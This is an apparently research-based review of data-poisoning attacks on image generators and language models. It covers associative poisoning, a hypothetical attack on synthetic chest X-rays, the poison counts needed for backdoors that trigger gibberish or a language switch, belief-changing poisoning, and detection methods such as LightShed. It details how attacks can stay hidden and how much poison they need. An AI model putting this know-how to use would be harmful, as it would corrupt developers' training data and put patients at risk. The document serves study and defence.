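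Other research doesn't settle whether GANs or diffusion models copy such statistics better. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found that GANs preserved the mix of attributes in their training data better than diffusion models did. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when comparing a large diffusion model with BigGAN, an older GAN, on CelebA. Both studies measured how often single features appear, not how often pairs appear together, so they don't directly test the gap in the table.

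### How well the change is hidden

Mohus and colleagues claim that the attack preserves the frequency of each feature and the quality of the pictures. Mathematically, the feature frequencies in the training data must stay the same. They also compared 12 feature frequencies in the output of clean and poisoned models and found no significant difference, with a smallest p-value of 0.14. However, a comparison with ten models per group can miss a real difference when the frequencies vary as widely as they did for high cheekbones.

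The choice of features adds to the uncertainty. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained diffusion models on unpoisoned CelebA data and compared how often features appeared in the output and in the data. The average shift was 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut features, such as being male or wearing glasses, and 3.25 points for features that are a matter of degree. Three of the four CelebA features in the attack (high cheekbones, an open mouth and lipstick) are of the second kind. Many faces lie close to the classifier's cutoff for these features, so a slight change in a picture can flip its label. This uncertainty helps an attacker, because a defender would expect some drift even without poison, but it also makes the claim of unchanged frequencies harder to confirm.

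The tables in Mohus and colleagues' study show significantly worse image quality, measured by FID, for both CelebA attacks on the GAN (p < 0.001 for high cheekbones and p = 0.038 for open mouths), although they write that clean and poisoned models reach nearly identical FID. Neither attack on the diffusion model changed FID significantly.

The claim that people can't see the attack is based on sets of sample pictures, without a test on human raters. It is plausible for single faces, but a viewer who sorted the faces into men and women might notice the change quite quickly. The attack is hidden mainly because nobody knows which pair of features to check. If the GANs produced men 42% of the time and high cheekbones 21% of the time, the measured correlations would mean that the share of men with high cheekbones rose from about 15% to 42%, while the share of women with them fell from 26% to 6%.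 A tester who suspected this pair would need only about 40 men from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, ignoring random differences between training runs.

### Where did 70,000 replacement pictures come from?

The worked example also replaces 58% of the training set, which would take more pictures than were available unless some were repeated. Mohus and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and took the replacement pictures from a held-out 20%. For CelebA, 20% is about 40,500 pictures, a third as many as in the training set. They acknowledge that this limits the attack to 20% of the total dataset if no picture may appear twice, and that the real limit is lower.

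The real limit is much lower, because the replacements have to come from particular groups. Only 13% of the faces are men with high cheekbones. If the held-out pictures have the same mix, they include about 5,300 such men, but the example requires 35,085. The attacker would have to use each of them six or seven times, and each woman without high cheekbones about three times.

Without reusing pictures, the attacker could make only about 5,300 replacements of each kind, 9% of the training set in total. The correlation in the data would rise from −0.24 to −0.06, not enough to cancel the natural link. Since the poisoned GANs reached a correlation of 0.440, the experiments almost certainly used many pictures more than once.

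The repeated pictures considerably weaken the claim that the attack is stealthy. Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, and a search for exact copies would find tens of thousands of them here. Removing them would also undo most of the attack. The repetition may have affected the FID results, because a third of the poisoned training set would be pictures of only a few thousand different men.

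An attacker who publishes a whole dataset could avoid this problem by choosing which genuine pictures to include. CelebA has more than 200,000 faces, including about 26,000 men with high cheekbones, which is enough to build a dataset of about 60,000 faces with the same four shares as the poisoned one and no picture repeated. A victim would see a normal collection of celebrity photographs. An attacker could also edit features directly with deepfake software, as Mohus and colleagues suggest, but this might leave detectable traces.

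### How much of the data the attacker must control

Few attackers control a whole dataset, so Mohus and colleagues also varied the share the attacker controlled. They used the GAN and the link between open mouths and lipstick, with ten models at each share. The effect was significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the data (p = 0.038) but not at 5% (p = 0.16), and it grew steadily as control increased. Ten models may be too few to detect a weak effect, so 5% isn't necessarily safe.

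The formula for the MCC explains the steady growth. An attacker who controls a tenth of the data can reach only a tenth of the maximum $\varepsilon$, so the correlation in the data moves only a tenth as far. For high cheekbones and being male, it would move by 0.12, which would halve the natural correlation without reversing it. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, the two features also appear in clean data, so the attacker has to outweigh all the clean pictures.

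An attacker could not realistically control 10% of a web-scale dataset. In 2023, $1,000 worth of expired domains would have given a buyer control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, a share 200 times smaller. The attack is more realistic for small, specialised datasets, or for links between features within one concept. If someone wants a text-to-image model to draw nurses in a certain way, their poisoned images compete only with other pictures of nurses. This is an extrapolation, because the study did not test any generator that takes prompts.

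Some evidence suggests that associations between features in web data carry over to large text-to-image models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. They could predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion from how often each gender appeared with particular words in the captions. Nobody had planted these associations, and a correlation across categories doesn't prove that changing the data would change the model to the same extent.

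A model that takes prompts might even exaggerate a link instead of weakening it. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify the links between gender and occupation in its training data by 12.57% on average. According to the paper, part of this increase may not be real amplification, because the captions in the training data contain details that short test prompts leave out.

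### Who would be harmed: the case of synthetic X-rays

A false link matters most when people use generated pictures as data. Hospitals can't freely share patients' scans, so researchers have begun to train medical classifiers on synthetic ones. Mohus and colleagues mention that an attacker might plant a link between a diagnosis and a gender.

Suppose half of the patients in a chest X-ray dataset are women, and 10% of each sex have pneumonia. Women with pneumonia and men with pneumonia then each make up 5% of the data. An attacker lowers the women's share to 1% and raises the men's to 9%, with matching changes among healthy patients. Overall, 10% of the patients still have pneumonia and half are still women, and the correlation between being female and having pneumonia is only −0.27. But pneumonia now appears in 2% of the women and 18% of the men.

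Suppose a patient's X-ray shows a shadow that is nine times as common with pneumonia as without it. A classifier trained on the clean data should put the probability of pneumonia at 50%. If a generator reproduced the planted link in full, a classifier trained on its output would put it at 16% for a woman and 66% for a man. Doctors who relied on that classifier would miss pneumonia in women and treat some men for a disease they don't have. Deleting the patients' sex from the records wouldn't help much, because a classifier can infer it from the image. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that identified the patient's sex correctly for 97% of real chest X-rays.

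Moroianu and colleagues' own project shows how widely such a flaw could spread. They trained a generator called RoentGen-v2 on 68,000 X-rays with radiologists' reports and used it to make 565,154 synthetic ones. Classifiers trained first on these and then on real X-rays were 6.5% more accurate than classifiers trained only on real ones, and the gap between patient groups in missed diagnoses shrank by 19.3%. The team released the generator and the synthetic X-rays publicly. If an attacker had poisoned the original data, classifiers at hospitals that never saw that data could learn the link.

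The project's method of making synthetic X-rays gives some protection. For each report, the project requested a picture for every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups, so the prompts contain no link between sex and disease. An attacker would have to make the generator draw the signs of pneumonia less clearly in women, which would bias the pictures while leaving the labels balanced. The project's automatic quality check might miss this, because it compared only the patient's apparent sex, ethnicity and age with the prompt. Links with features that no prompt mentions, such as a medical device in the picture, could also remain. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

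Synthetic X-rays can also be used to test fairness. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes a generator that makes test sets for comparing a classifier's accuracy across patient groups. If a poisoned generator produced both the training data and the test set, the classifier's errors could be scored as correct. The researchers first checked that results on synthetic X-rays agreed with results on real ones for each patient group. This check could expose a false link between features, as long as the real X-rays were clean.

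By October 2026, researchers were testing ways to screen synthetic X-rays before adding them to a dataset. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) evaluates separate checks for an image's quality, origin and provenance. Knowing where an image came from would help a hospital avoid a generator it distrusts. But a good-quality X-ray from a trusted generator would pass these checks even if it belonged to a set with a planted link between features.

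### Related work on tables and text

No one seems to have independently replicated the experiments by December 2026. Mohus and colleagues suggest that language models are also vulnerable, but they tested only images. The closest evidence for other kinds of data comes from attacks that differ in important ways.

*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that write synthetic tables, such as patient records, after seeing up to 100 example rows in the prompt. The attacker plants false links in some of these rows, not in the training data. In one test, the examples gave high incomes more often to Black women and white men than to white women and Black men. Comparing incomes by gender alone or by race alone would not reveal this pattern. The language model reproduced it, and did so more strongly when the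 prompt contained more examples. Mohus and colleagues described this kind of link among three features in theory but did not test it.

The links also carried over to classifiers trained on the synthetic tables. In real data, diabetes is related to age, and the attacker added young adults labelled as diabetic to weaken that relation. When 60% of the 80 examples were poisoned and a classifier was trained on one large model's tables, the gap in predicted diabetes between young adults and everyone else was 0.19, down from 0.37 without the attack. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

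These results call for some caution. Unlike associative poisoning, the attack also distorted the frequencies of single features, and the distortion grew with the share of poisoned examples. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Recasens and colleagues report a gap between racial groups of −0.12 in one place and −0.52 in another for the same classifier, which learned to predict reoffending from a smaller model's unpoisoned tables.

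*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes poisoned training data that changes how a text summarisation model portrays groups of people. For example, the model might present men as leaders more often than women, while its summaries remain fluent and keep their overall meaning. This resembles associative poisoning because each summary could pass as normal and the bias shows up only across many of them. But it lacks the defining requirement of associative poisoning, which here would mean that the attacker keeps the frequency of each group and role fixed.

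Classifiers are also vulnerable to planted correlations. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents an attack that adds training examples chosen to strengthen the correlation between a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and the classifier's output. It proves that an attacker who can add unlimited examples can make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats features as independent within each category, as unfair as possible. The largest effects in CelebA also depended on heavy poisoning, with more than half of the data replaced.

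## Poisoned language models, from triggered gibberish to changed beliefs

Data poisoning can make a language model write gibberish, switch to another language or state a falsehood as fact. These attacks need very different amounts of poison, mainly because only some of them compete with clean text.

### Gibberish after a trigger

The simplest of these attacks makes a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested it in 2024 on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and suggest that it could protect copyright. Website owners could put the trigger on their pages, and a chatbot that looked up one of those pages would be unable to give a useful answer.

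At a poison rate of 0.1%, the models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger. The researchers then cut the rate tenfold several times, and the attack still clearly worked at 0.001%. But they trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so each cut in the rate also cut the amount of poisoned data tenfold, and the experiment couldn't show whether the rate or the amount mattered.

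The difference matters in practice because developers usually train larger models on more data. If an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, an attacker needs 20 times as many poisoned documents for a training set 20 times as large, but if it depends on the count, the same number is enough for both.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues separated the two by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times.

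The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' text by more than 200, and the researchers consider a rise of 50 noticeable damage. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

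The number 250 is specific to this attack. Any nonsense counted as success, so the models had very little to learn. A more complicated behaviour might need more examples, but Souly and colleagues leave this question open.

### Why the count can matter more than the rate

A simple model of training shows when each quantity should matter. Let $s$ be the strength of the association between the trigger and the gibberish. Suppose each poisoned document adds an amount $a$ to it, and each clean document erases a small fraction $\delta$ of it. After $T$ documents, a share $r$ of which are poison, the strength is approximately

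$$s \approx \frac{a\,r}{\delta}\left(1-e^{-\delta T}\right)$$

If clean text erases the association quickly, the exponential term vanishes and $s$ approaches $ar/\delta$. Only the rate $r$ matters then, because clean text keeps erasing the effect of earlier poison. If clean text erases very little during training, the formula reduces to $s \approx a\,r\,T$, so only the number of poisoned documents, $rT$, matters.

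Souly and colleagues' results fit the second case. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to respond to it normally. They can weaken the backdoor only by accident, when training on them changes weights that the backdoor also depends on.

Model size may also have helped, because larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues' largest models also had the most clean data, so faster learning could have hidden some dilution. The runs with half and double the data are a partial check, because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. The results stayed similar, but the amounts differed only fourfold.

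### Switching to another language

Souly and colleagues next tested the more controlled of their two backdoors, the switch from English to German. This attack must keep the output fluent, so degrading the text isn't enough. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published copies saved at many stages of training, so the researchers could resume training from any of them with poisoned data added.

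They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples, and a lower rate only meant that reaching that number took longer. In another test, they added poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of ordinary training. The backdoor became strong after four poisoned batches each time, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean data had no visible effect. This is better evidence against the role of model size, because the model was the same throughout.

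Four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. But these batches contained only poisoned examples, which had less effect when many of them were in the same batch, so the larger number doesn't prove that a language switch is 16 times as hard to teach. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples, whatever the size of each update.

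Without the trigger, the poisoned models kept writing English as reliably as before. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too, but further training on clean data almost eliminated this error. One backdoored model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks differed from the original's by at most 1 percentage point.

Clean training also weakened the backdoor itself, but much more slowly. In one test, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 would lower it about as much as going from 10 to 100. A constant erasure rate $\delta$ would remove the backdoor faster, so the simple model probably overstates how much the poison rate matters.

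Souly and colleagues also found that the count mattered more than the rate when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead of pre-training data.

### Larger models and much more clean text

Developers often train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest models have far more than 13 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a test closer to those conditions. Its developers put harmless backdoors into a family of French and English models and released the models so that other researchers could practise detecting the backdoors. One trigger switches the output from English to French, and another switches it from English to German.

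| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The models were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which is more than 1,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. Each poisoned example appeared only once. The backdoors therefore survived much more dilution than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and in a model almost twice as large as their largest.

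But the developers used 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, about 100 times as many as the 250 documents. The results show that a tiny share of the dataset can be enough at this scale, but they can't show whether 250 documents would be. The experiment also isn't fully independent, because the poison came from a collaboration with three members of Souly's team. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of 250 documents on a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

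### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to a fixed amount of poison can make a triggered behaviour much stronger. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy more powerful.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt for them contained the trigger. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up such a trait from unrelated data if it started from the same weights as the model that produced the data. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 5,000 lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists, and the model answered in German in 72.0% of conversations that contained the trigger and in none that didn't.

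Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on poisoned data alone produced no German. More poisoned data couldn't replace the clean data either. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Suppose the strength of the trait depends on two features of a prompt, the task (writing a list of numbers) and the trigger:

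$$\hat{y} = w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\,x_{\text{trigger}}$$

The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data don't determine which one causes the trait. Training that favours small weights assigns the larger weight to the larger feature. If $x_{\text{task}}=3$ and $x_{\text{trigger}}=1$, the smallest weights that produce the full trait ($\hat{y}=1$) are 0.3 and 0.1. The trigger therefore produces only a tenth of the effect in a conversation about something else. Clean lists contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they push $w_{\text{task}}$ to zero, and $w_{\text{trigger}}$ has to rise to 1.

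The same thing happened in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

A minimum amount of poison was still necessary. In another experiment, training on obsolete bird names made a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples among many clean ones, the model did this in 77.3% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in the same total amount of data, it did so in 7.7%.

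These experiments fine-tuned finished models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. Ordinary web text is much more varied, so the same strengthening may not occur in pre-training. But the results refute the assumption that clean data can only dilute a backdoor. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned lists, so there is no reason to expect clean data to strengthen a change that has no trigger.

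### What survives post-training

Most people use a language model only after post-training has turned it into an assistant, and researchers disagree about how many backdoors survive that step. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1%, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three attacks survived: the gibberish backdoor, a backdoor that makes the model repeat the private instructions in its prompt, and an attack that changes the model's beliefs without a trigger. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no consistent effect on safety. Its trigger still changed the models' answers, but often into incoherent text.

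Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pre-training backdoors did not survive post-training, which considerably limits what the figure of 250 documents implies for a finished chatbot. They note that backdoors persisted more in larger models in earlier experiments, although researchers had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning. But more recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that triggered behaviour from pre-training could survive clean post-training, and that it became stronger as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

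These studies differ in their behaviours, triggers and training methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. No single experiment has shown that about 250 poisoned documents in a large model's pre-training data can produce a working backdoor in the final assistant.

### Early attacks on opinions

The first attacks on language models' opinions poisoned the examples used for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Wan and colleagues attacked T5, an older language model, and needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make it treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. If an attacker chose the name of a politician or product as the trigger, any user who mentioned it would set off the effect, so the attacker wouldn't have to get it into users' prompts.

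That result is now mainly of historical interest, but newer models have the same weakness. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks that bias how a model handles one kind of task, such as writing poems. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average success rate on one task ranged from 16% to 67%, depending on the model and on how the chosen content appeared in the poisoned examples.

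Most of those experiments used ten poisoned examples, about 1% of the fine-tuning set. On one story-writing task, doubling the number raised the success rate in seven of eight configurations. The largest increase was from 4.8% to 28.6%. The experiment didn't vary the amount of clean data, so the gain could be due to the number of poisoned examples or to their share of the fine-tuning set.

### Changing beliefs for every user

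Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tried to change beliefs in pre-training, without a trigger. They used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. They picked the favoured product in each pair at random, and for each fact they chose the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each of the 100 comparisons they wrote 50 questions, put 40 into the poison with answers that supported the chosen side, and kept 10 for testing.

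The researchers tested each model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to two prepared answers to a question, one favouring each side. The attack succeeded if the attacker's answer was more probable. At a poison rate of 0.1%, models of every size from 604 million to 7 billion parameters leaned towards the attacker's side in both kinds of comparison, even after post-training.

The test compares the probabilities a model gives two sentences, but the model might never write either of them. If a clean model gives the false answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the true one 2 in 1,000, a small shift can reverse the order without changing what most users see. The test questions also came from the same set as the poisoned ones, so the results don't show whether the false belief would appear in an essay about mountains. The researchers tried lower poison rates only with the gibberish attack,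 so the experiment doesn't show how much poison it takes to instill a false belief.

Graf and colleagues filled part of that gap in 2026. They reused three of the company pairs, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and tested poison rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Before post-training, the largest model favoured the attacker's company more often than a clean one did, by 19.0, 18.7 and 11.2 percentage points respectively, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold still left more than half the effect.

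But instruction tuning removed most of the shift. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model finished only 2.6 points above a clean one. These results look worse for the attacker than Zhang, Rando and colleagues' results, although Graf and colleagues used more poison per belief. They used the whole 0.1% on one pair of companies, about 52 million tokens for the largest model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues' 100 million tokens covered 100 pairs, or about 1 million each if they divided the poison evenly. The post-training data and methods, which neither team varied systematically, are a more likely cause of the difference than the amount of poison.

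### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added false medical articles to The Pile, a public collection of training text. In the first experiments, the articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery or medications and made up 0.5% or 1.0% of the training data. They trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each, and others with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. Generating 50,000 fake articles cost less than $100.

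The researchers then had the models complete short phrases about medical subjects and reviewed hundreds of the passages by hand. The poisoned models produced more harmful content than the clean ones. In a later experiment with vaccine misinformation, a poison rate of 0.001% was enough to measurably increase harmful content. In a training set of 104.7 billion tokens, that would be about a million tokens, two to three times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

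Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the attack, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general language tests and the usual tests of medical knowledge, including questions from medical licensing exams. This is unsurprising given the size of the tests. Alber and colleagues used 1,273 questions from one exam benchmark. If 13 of them concerned a poisoned subject and the model got every one wrong, its score would fall by at most about 1 percentage point, which is less than the margin of sampling error for a model that answers 30% correctly. Models this small also tend to do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

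Alber and colleagues tested models that only complete text, so the results are weak evidence of how a medical chatbot would behave after post-training. The models are also tiny by current standards. A larger model might repeat fewer false claims because it has learned more medicine, or it might repeat them more convincingly.

### Does the count still matter without a trigger?

The argument that the number of poisoned pages matters, rather than their share of the dataset, depended on the trigger being absent from clean text, but a lot of clean text discusses subjects like vaccines. Suppose one in every million web pages discusses a particular drug, and an attacker adds 250 pages with a false claim about it. A training set of 100 million pages would contain 100 clean pages about the drug, so the poison would make up 71% of the pages on the subject. A set of 10 billion would contain 10,000 clean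 pages about it, and the poison would make up 2.4%. If the balance of text on a subject determines what the model believes, the attacker has to add more poison as the dataset grows.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) supports the idea that a false claim has to outweigh true ones. It describes models further trained on a mixture of true and false statements about the same facts. The models gave the false answer more often as the share of false statements rose. When that share was 90% or 100%, they did so in over 55% of cases, with a maximum of about 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even then, many answers were ambiguous, and the models' answers about some facts were much harder to change than their answers about others.

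The same experiments also suggest that poison can work quickly when the training mixture contains no true statements to counter it. In that case, the models' preferences shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens. The change came in sudden steps, so a developer who checked a model only once during training could easily miss it.

Draganov and colleagues' experiments with untriggered preferences also pointed to the rate. Graf and colleagues' results, however, look more like a count. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poison rate gives a larger model more poison. This makes it possible to compare models that trained on similar amounts of poison at rates ten times apart:

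| Model | Poison rate | Approximate poison tokens | Shift towards the attacker's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
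| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

In each pair of rows, a tenfold difference in the rate changes the shift by less than 5 points. The shift changes much more when the count also changes. In the 65-million-parameter model, for example, it rises from 3.0 points at a rate of 0.001% to 18.6 at 0.1%. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect much better than the rate does, at least before post-training.

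This is less surprising if few web pages compare these companies. Most words make up only a small share of a training set, and a comparison between two specific companies must be rarer still. The poison may then have had almost no clean text to counter it, and the question itself would have worked much like a trigger. Larger models might also have learned more from each poisoned token, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. Each score comes from only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs, so small differences between rows mean little.

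If this explanation is right, how easily an attacker can implant a false belief depends mainly on how much clean text contradicts it. An attacker could easily make a model praise an obscure product but would struggle to change what it writes about Mount Everest. Medicine includes both rarely and widely discussed subjects. Alber and colleagues found that, in The Pile, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent medical concepts, while the names of particular drugs were among the rarest.

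A direct test would plant the same number of false documents in several training sets that differ only in how much accurate text they contain on the subject. Repeating the comparison in models of different sizes would separate the effect of dilution from that of faster learning. No published study seems to have done this for pre-training.

### General damage follows the rate

The rate clearly matters when poison makes a model worse at everything, which is the kind of damage that Poison Fountain aims for. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase $\Delta$ approximately followed a power law:

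$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. Both changed during training and were higher for larger models. The exponent $a$ determines how much protection a low poison rate gives. Cutting the rate tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold if $a$ is 2, but only fourfold if $a$ is 0.6.

Halder and colleagues proved that smooth models of training normally lead to an exponent of 2. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights barely raises the loss. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the damage grows with $\varepsilon^2$. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so this theory must be incomplete.

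Their explanation is that much useful information comes from rare examples, so a training method that limits the influence of unusual examples protects the model from poison but also discards some of that information. In a simplified regression model, the best compromise gives an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ when data are limited relative to the size of the model and $2-2/q$ when they are plentiful, where a lower $q$ means extreme examples are more common. With $q=3$, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so a small amount of poison does relatively more damage when data are limited. The link between this model and real language models is still a hypothesis.

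The experiments used higher poison rates than most backdoor research because they were designed to measure general damage. Their results fit the simple account in which clean and poisoned data compete. Corrupted text of this kind conflicts with ordinary language everywhere, so every clean document helps repair the damage.

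## Detecting and preventing each kind of attack

Developers already filter bad captions and junk text out of web data, which may remove the crudest poison before anyone suspects an attack. To catch better-disguised poison, they need to check the whole dataset or the finished model, and every kind of check misses some attacks completely.

### Checking one item at a time

An alignment filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, then drops the worst matches. Shan and colleagues tested this filter and several other defences on their own poison, with 300 poisoned pictures per attacked concept. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 10% of clean data. In the table, recall is the share of the poison that a method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that were poison.

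| Method | Type of poison | Recall | Precision | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment filter | Dirty-label | 89% | 91% | – |
| Alignment filter | Nightshade | 47% | 63% | Less than 4% |
| Removing data with high training loss | Nightshade | 47% | 73% | Less than 5% |
| Looking for unusual gradients | Nightshade | Less than 32% | – | – |
| Writing new captions for all pictures | Nightshade | – | – | Less than 6% |

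The alignment filter catches a picture of a cat captioned "dog" because CLIP gives the pair a low score. Nightshade mainly affects the image generator's own encoder, not CLIP, so its poisoned pairs still score fairly high. An alignment model built to share the generator's weaknesses might work better, but Shan and colleagues left that for later research.

Recaptioning images fails for a similar reason. The captioning model usually describes a Nightshade picture of a dog as a dog, which is the caption the attacker wanted. Recaptioning should work much better against dirty-label poison, because the new caption for a mislabeled picture of a cat would probably mention a cat.

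Nightshade images also tend to have a high training loss, but so does a lot of ordinary web data. Filtering by loss left 159 of the 300 poisoned images in place, more than enough for the attack to work. Such a filter would also remove unusual clean images, which help a model draw rare subjects.

The precision figures are much higher than a developer could expect on web data. A precision of 91%, with a recall of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, implies that about half of the tested pictures were poisoned. If one picture in 1,000 were poisoned, precision would fall below 1%, and the filter would discard about 112 clean pictures for each poisoned one. This loss matters less to a developer who already drops the worst-matching tenth of the data to improve quality.

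These filters are unlikely to stop a well-placed logo. Jang and colleagues found that adding one changed a picture's alignment score by only 0.008 on average. Associative poisoning can use genuine, correctly labelled pictures, so a filter that checks each picture separately would not detect it.

### LightShed and the dispute over artists' protection

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a detector that looks for the perturbation itself. Anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze, so the researchers could make their own poisoned pictures and train the detector on them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works. An autoencoder learns to ignore what a picture $x$ shows and to reconstruct only the perturbation, $\hat{\delta}$. If the entropy of $\hat{\delta}$ (a measure of how much information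 it contains) is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the perturbation:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no clean ones, while the alignment filter would miss about half of the poisoned pictures. LightShed also recognises perturbations from several other tools, including Glaze, but it can't detect dirty-label poison or a repeated logo, because neither needs a perturbation. If an attacker kept a new method private, LightShed's developers would also have no examples to learn from.

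LightShed defends companies against sabotage, but it also attacks a protection that artists use to deter companies from training on their work. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it, because a developer who discards the poisoned pictures is doing what the artists asked. That argument no longer holds if developers use LightShed, which can also remove the poison and make the pictures usable for training again.

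Publishing such a tool could help companies that ignore artists' wishes. But a company could also build one in secret, and artists would keep trusting a protection that no longer worked. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk, and her team hopes the work will lead to stronger tools.

Removing protective perturbations may not require specialised software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary image-editing models remove many kinds of these perturbations, and that they did better than LightShed against Mist.

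### Looking at the whole dataset

Poisoning a concept adds pictures of it to the dataset, so a developer could look for words that have suddenly become more common. Shan and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing two random samples of 500,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a large web dataset. More than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples by chance. Adding 300 poisoned pictures changed the frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the attacked concepts. A 30% threshold would therefore flag about a fifth of all concepts and miss most of the attacks.

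A logo is easier to find when it repeats across images. When GPT-4o viewed several of Jang and colleagues' poisoned images together, it consistently found the logo in later images after finding it in one. The researchers gave examples but no detection rate, and they considered the method too expensive for large datasets.

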